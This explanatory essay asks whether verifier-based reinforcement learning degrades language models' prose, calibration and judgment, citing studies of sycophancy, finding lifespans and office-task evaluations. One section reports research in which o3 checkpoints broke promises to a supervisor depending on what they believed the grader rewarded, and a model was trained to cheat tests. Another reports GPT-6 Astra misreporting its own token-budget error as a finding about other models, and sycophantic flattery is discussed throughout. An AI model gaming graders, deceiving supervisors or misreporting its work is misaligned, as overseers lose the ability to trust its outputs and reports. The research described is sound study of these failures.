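Anthropic's documents for customers present Claude's improved writing as a feature. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says the model explains its code changes in plain language and clearly reports what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 write more clearly than the previous generation. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that Anthropic acknowledged users' concerns about how Opus 5 communicated. Early testers praised Opus 5.5's prose, though Anthropic chose which testers to quote.

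Independent measurements are consistent with the direction of change Anthropic reported. In Clark and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features across chat, coding and essays. In eight of these, the two models' 95% intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same few conversations and essays, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

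Claude Opus 5.5 codes better and writes more clearly than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as a major step up from Opus 5, and according to the prompting guide, it tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens. Saving tokens therefore doesn't always make prose harder to read. But the savings may have come from taking fewer steps rather than writing shorter sentences, so this doesn't refute the idea that a length penalty can damage prose.

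*AI Tells* (2026), a larger study of word choice, compared articles by ten models on 9,974 topics with human articles from before ChatGPT. Every model received the same fixed prompt, with no request to sound human. The study was done by Graphite, which Franzen (2026) describes as a digital marketing agency in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*. Graphite sells services to companies that publish online, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

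| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from human word use | 19% smaller than for Opus 5 | 8% larger than for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mannered-prose score (human articles = 1) | about 1.6 | about 1.2 |
| Em dashes | 99% fewer than Opus 5 | 95% fewer than GPT-5 |

The first row compares how often each word appears in the two collections, a measure that fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. "Mannered prose" means metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. Claude Opus 5 itself assigned these scores and judged Opus 5.5 to be 37% less mannered than Opus 5, which implies that Opus 5 scored about 2.5 times as high as the human articles.

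GPT-6 Astra moved away from human word use, but it was still less mannered than Opus 5.5. Neither measure tests whether readers understand the text, since a clear article can use words in unusual proportions. Astra also had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, so one unverifiable ability improved while its vocabulary became less human.

Graphite also counted "tells", words and phrases that a model uses at least twice as often as people do. Anthropic had almost eliminated the em dash, the best known of these habits, but Opus 5.5 still had 2,548 tells, only 4% fewer than Opus 5's 2,666. Many of them had changed. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "this matters" 116 times as often as people do.

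Complaints have continued. In mid-November, Fogarty (2026) reported in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* that the startup investor Y Combinator thinks AI's writing is getting worse.

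## Whether the losses are inherent or passing (late 2026)

By autumn 2026, companies had reversed some of the losses that users complained about. GPT-6 Astra guessed less often than its predecessor and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote more plainly than Opus 5, though both companies still relied heavily on reinforcement learning. These repairs don't fully settle whether the losses are inherent, because people use "inherent" to mean three different things.

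### Three meanings of "inherent"

*Necessary damage* is the claim that rewarding only correct answers must make a model worse at something else. If this is true, every run that uses only a verifier should leave the model with worse prose, more guessing or more overconfidence. A company that doubles its verifier training for the next generation would then have more to repair, and the repair would undo part of the gain in math. One well-measured run in which math improved and nothing else declined would refute the claim. Huan and colleagues' RLVR model comes close, since it got no worse on any of their tests, but they didn't test its prose or its tendency to abstain.

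*A lower ceiling* means that other skills may improve under verifier training, but never as far as they would under training that rewards them. The next generation of models could then be better at everything while its prose falls further behind its math. In a weak sense this is almost certainly true, because a model that practices conversation should get better at it than one that practices algebra. Yin and colleagues confirmed this by changing prompts and rewards separately. The limit is serious only if adding the missing practice makes the model worse at math.

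*Scarce judgment* is the claim that developers can remove the losses, but only by paying for judgments that cost more than checking an answer. If this is right, the next models will improve quickly where judgments are cheap. For example, a program can count em dashes, and Anthropic has nearly eliminated them. Progress will be slow where only an expert can tell good work from bad, and it will vary between companies depending on which judgments they buy.

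### Models that learn what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, casts doubt on the usual remedy of adding more rewards. It examines whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader will reward. The two usually coincide, so watching the model doesn't reveal which one it follows.

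Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They taught the beliefs through training because a model might not believe such claims in a prompt, or might recognize them as a test.

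They applied this method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each one broke its promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

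The important change, shown in the last column, is that the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader. The increase from 40% to 87% doesn't mean that the model became more dishonest overall, because the earlier checkpoint broke its promise far more than 40% of the time before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents lowered the rate by drawing attention to honesty.

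A second experiment used harmless coding style preferences. In one set of documents, users preferred for-loops and the grader preferred list comprehensions, a more compact way to write the same step. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, although the trend varied from test to test. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve a grader, the results changed little during training, so the later checkpoints probably hadn't just become better at learning from documents.

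Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models learn more about how developers train them. They also argue that it may be hard to remove. If a model has learned the wrong goal, developers normally add training cases where pursuing that goal earns a low reward. But a model that predicts its graders well earns a high reward in those cases too. By the same reasoning, a company that adds a reward for clear writing might get a model that writes clearly only when it predicts that the writing will be graded.

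This is a serious objection to treating the problem as a matter of missing rewards, but it applies to RLHF and rubrics as much as to verifiers, because the researchers count reward models and monitors as graders too. The experiment doesn't show how much of the tendency remained in the o3 that OpenAI released after further training. Some of the tendency may also come from flawed verifiers. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, so closing the loopholes that let models cheat might reduce the tendency.

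Other researchers have argued for narrower conflicts. Ma and colleagues proved that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require training updates in partly different directions, Kirchner and colleagues found a "legibility tax", and *The Reasoning Trap* calls its trade-off between tool use and honesty unavoidable. In all three cases, the size of the loss depended on the method, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using a verifier causes a fixed loss.

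The argument from scarce judgment is stronger for long projects than for prose. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's point that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A program can check a math answer in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile. A single GRPO update from a group of eight attempts would require eight research projects. A better grader can't remove the delay in getting results, though it might learn to predict which projects will succeed.

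### Losses as a matter of priorities

Developers who have spoken publicly about their models' writing tend to describe the losses as the result of choices. Altman said that OpenAI had put its effort into other things when it made GPT-5.2, and Kernion blamed a balance of rewards that Anthropic could change. The best support for this view is that companies have released models that fixed a particular fault while still improving at reasoning.

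One such fault is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT's chat interface and found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users less than ChatGPT-4o did and was less likely to reinforce their delusions. The paper concludes that companies' policy choices influence these behaviors. GPT-5 had much more reasoning training than GPT-4o, so such training didn't prevent the improvement, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell what caused it.

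The same paper reports that one model, accessed through the same API, completely reversed its behavior within two months. Such a fast change suggests that companies can easily alter this behavior. It also means that outsiders who test a model only once may be measuring temporary behavior. The newer models still showed substantial levels of the bad behaviors.

Some experienced users think the older faults have mostly gone. Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 extensively before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the best models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one person's impression, and it probably reflects the work he gives the model. Fable 5.1, the preceding version, still gave wrong answers to about 22 of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions.

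Explaining the losses by companies' priorities fits almost any outcome. Whether or not a model's prose improves, the result can be attributed to how much priority the company gave it. Only a large, well-documented effort that failed to improve a skill would count against this explanation. It also overlaps with the explanation based on scarce judgment, because one reason to put math before prose is that a verifier makes progress in math easier.

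### How long reported weaknesses last

A study from Stanford University offers the broadest evidence on whether the weaknesses of language models pass. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original one:

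relative effect = effect in current models / effect in the original paper

They classify a finding as expired if this ratio is 0.2 or less. For example, a 2023 paper found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, so that weakness would count as expired once the fitted rate fell to 11%. An expired weakness can still be common enough to cause trouble, and it may remain strong in some models.

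| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged, miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | inventing names of software packages, hallucinating about niche subjects, favoring longer answers as a judge |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | praising whatever the user prefers, favoring one's own output as a judge, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

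The improvement on invented citations goes well beyond the threshold. Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate them, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the best models' fabrication rate is at or near zero. But the problems of invented package names and false statements about niche subjects have only lessened, so hallucination as a whole hasn't gone away.

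*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский on the Russian site TechInsider, gives the average lifespan of a weakness as about 16 months, but also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication. The two figures are compatible if the average covers only the weaknesses that had disappeared. If the pattern holds, a weakness reported today has a less than even chance of disappearing within 16 months.

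The weakness that disappeared fastest was reasoning too long about simple arithmetic, which lasted about six weeks after it was described. It is also the weakness most obviously connected to reasoning training, so at least one side effect of that training was easy to remove.

Queen and Zou's sample favors temporary weaknesses, because a weakness had to be noticed, published and widely cited to be included, and developers had the most reason to fix those. According to Губайловский, the original papers date from late 2022 to late 2025, so the sample leaves out the 2026 complaints about dense prose. The study is good evidence that developers can usually repair a known and measurable fault. It can't show how many new faults each generation of models brings, and it doesn't separate the effects of verifiers from those of other changes.

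### Why flattery grew

Of the findings that have strengthened, flattery most resembles the losses in this debate, but verifiers are probably not its main cause. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy, presented models with both sides of moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models told whichever side was asking that it wasn't in the wrong. The human preference datasets that developers use for training reward this behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model praised even harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes.

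*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) traces two forms of sycophancy through 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Every base model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. The base models mostly did not drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every model showed this behavior after post-training. The paper covers SFT and preference training, so a model can learn to give in without training against a verifier.

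Queen and Zou found that recent models have largely stopped giving in when challenged, but increasingly give praise that follows the user's preference. Giving in is easy to score because the original answer was correct and the model should keep it, while deciding whether praise is deserved requires an opinion about the work. This contrast fits the scarce-judgment explanation well. An added difficulty is that cheap judgments can be worse than none, since thumbs-up ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect but training on them teaches the model to flatter.

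Growing self-preference in AI judges matters for the same reason, since they too are a cheap substitute for human raters. If they increasingly prefer their own output, the rewards and tests that rely on them become less reliable as models improve. A company can reduce the problem by using a judge from another model family, but its model may then learn that family's style.

### Open-ended work in the autumn of 2026

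Several tests from October and November 2026 show a large gap between models' performance on work that programs can check and on work that programs can't. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Human graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

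*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that it communicated little.

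In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which agrees with Queen and Zou's result on AI judges.

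But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above Fable 5.1's October average, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. The two rounds may not be exactly comparable, since Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It had already removed basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Dropping solved tasks lowers later averages, so it can't explain Fable's gain.

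Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, where Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They still differed by 17 points on office work. If verifier training set a fixed limit on open-ended skill, models with similar benchmark results should have been closer on office work. Something else that the companies did differently must matter a great deal, but neither has said what.

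The evaluation organization METR found a similar division in November. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization but did worse on tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

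In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this difference a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They don't claim that training must produce it, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, but that understanding them would take much more work.

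None of these results shows a loss. A model can do worse than a person without doing worse than an earlier model, and METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can widen even as models improve at both. If a model's score rises from 60 to 90 on checkable tasks and its success rate on open-ended work rises from 30 to 40, the gap grows from 30 points to 50. The evidence is therefore consistent with a lower ceiling or scarce judgment, but it doesn't support the claim that the training necessarily causes damage.

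A missing verifier doesn't fully explain the slower gains either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could measure their progress, because a better technique produces a better model. With thousands of dollars of computing time, their best attempts still achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique. A task with a clear final score can still require a long series of intermediate choices that nobody scores.

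### An experiment that could decide

Released models differ in too many ways to separate the three claims, but a controlled experiment could do it. It would start from one large base model and give it a small set of examples to imitate, so that it could already converse and decline questions. Without that step it would have little to lose, which is why R1-Zero's poor chat scores prove so little. Copies of this model would then go through four reinforcement learning runs with equal computing budgets:

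- one with a verifier alone, on math and code;
- one with half its budget on the same problems and half on open-ended requests, scored by reward models and rubrics;
- a copy of the mixed run whose reward models learned from a tenth as many human judgments;
- one with open-ended requests alone.

Comparing the runs at equal budgets helps a company decide how best to use a fixed amount of computing. But the mixed run includes only half as much math training as the verifier-only run, so a lower math score could come from less training instead of the other rewards. To isolate the other rewards' effect on math, researchers should compare the finished mixed model with the verifier-only model halfway through its run, at a constant learning rate. Yin and colleagues needed a similar correction to show that adding math hadn't lowered their model's chat score.

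People would compare each checkpoint's responses with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote which. They shouldn't be the people whose preferences trained the reward models. They should also answer questions about what they read, or look for planted errors under a time limit, since readers may like a text they haven't understood. Programs could score abstention and calibration on fresh questions.

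The three claims would then lead to different results:

| | Verifier-only run | Mixed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary damage | some ratings fall below the starting model's | ratings recover only if the model gives up some of its math |
| Lower ceiling | ratings hold or rise, but stay below those of the open-ended run | ratings rise further than in the verifier-only run |
| Scarce judgment | either result is possible | ratings are clearly better in the run with more human judgments |

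More than one claim could be true. If the mixed run matched the verifier-only run in math and the open-ended run in prose, even with a tenth of the judgments, that would be very strong evidence that the losses are a matter of priorities.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether the repair depends on what the mixed model has learned about graders. Researchers would teach copies of the model that graders no longer care about clarity, then ask people to rate the copies' prose again. If the prose got much worse, the model had learned to write clearly for graders rather than for readers.

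The human ratings would be expensive but not impossible. Suppose that readers truly prefer one model's responses 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 784

comparisons. With ten checkpoints in each of four runs, that comes to about 31,000 comparisons, or some 2,600 hours of work at five minutes each. The true number would be higher, because ratings by the same person aren't independent, and a preference of 52% would take about six times as many. Bhaskar and colleagues' blind test had only 50 requests, so even its 62% preference could have been chance.

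### The nearest public evidence

No published study combines all of these features, but several have some of them:

| | Large model | Different rewards from the same start | Tests during training | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | GPT-4 family | yes | yes | yes, for school math only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | no | after each stage | not at each stage |
| Yin and colleagues | no, mostly 4 billion parameters | yes | some | no |
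| Højmark and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |

Kirchner and colleagues' experiment has the most important parts of the design, because it measured how well people could check a model's solutions with and without a reward for legibility. But solutions to school problems are a narrow sample of prose, and the experiment didn't test whether mixing in other tasks would have avoided the legibility tax.

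Yin and colleagues come closest on the mixture, but they rely on AI judges. This is a larger weakness now that Queen and Zou have found that such judges increasingly favor their own output.

The o3 checkpoints could fill part of the gap. OpenAI has already done a large training run that aimed at capabilities and left out safety training, and it kept checkpoints from early and late in the run. Having blind readers compare explanations from the two stages would cost a tiny fraction of what the training did. The comparison would show whether a frontier model's writing got worse as its reasoning improved, though it would not include a mixed run, and the rewards may not have come only from verifiers.
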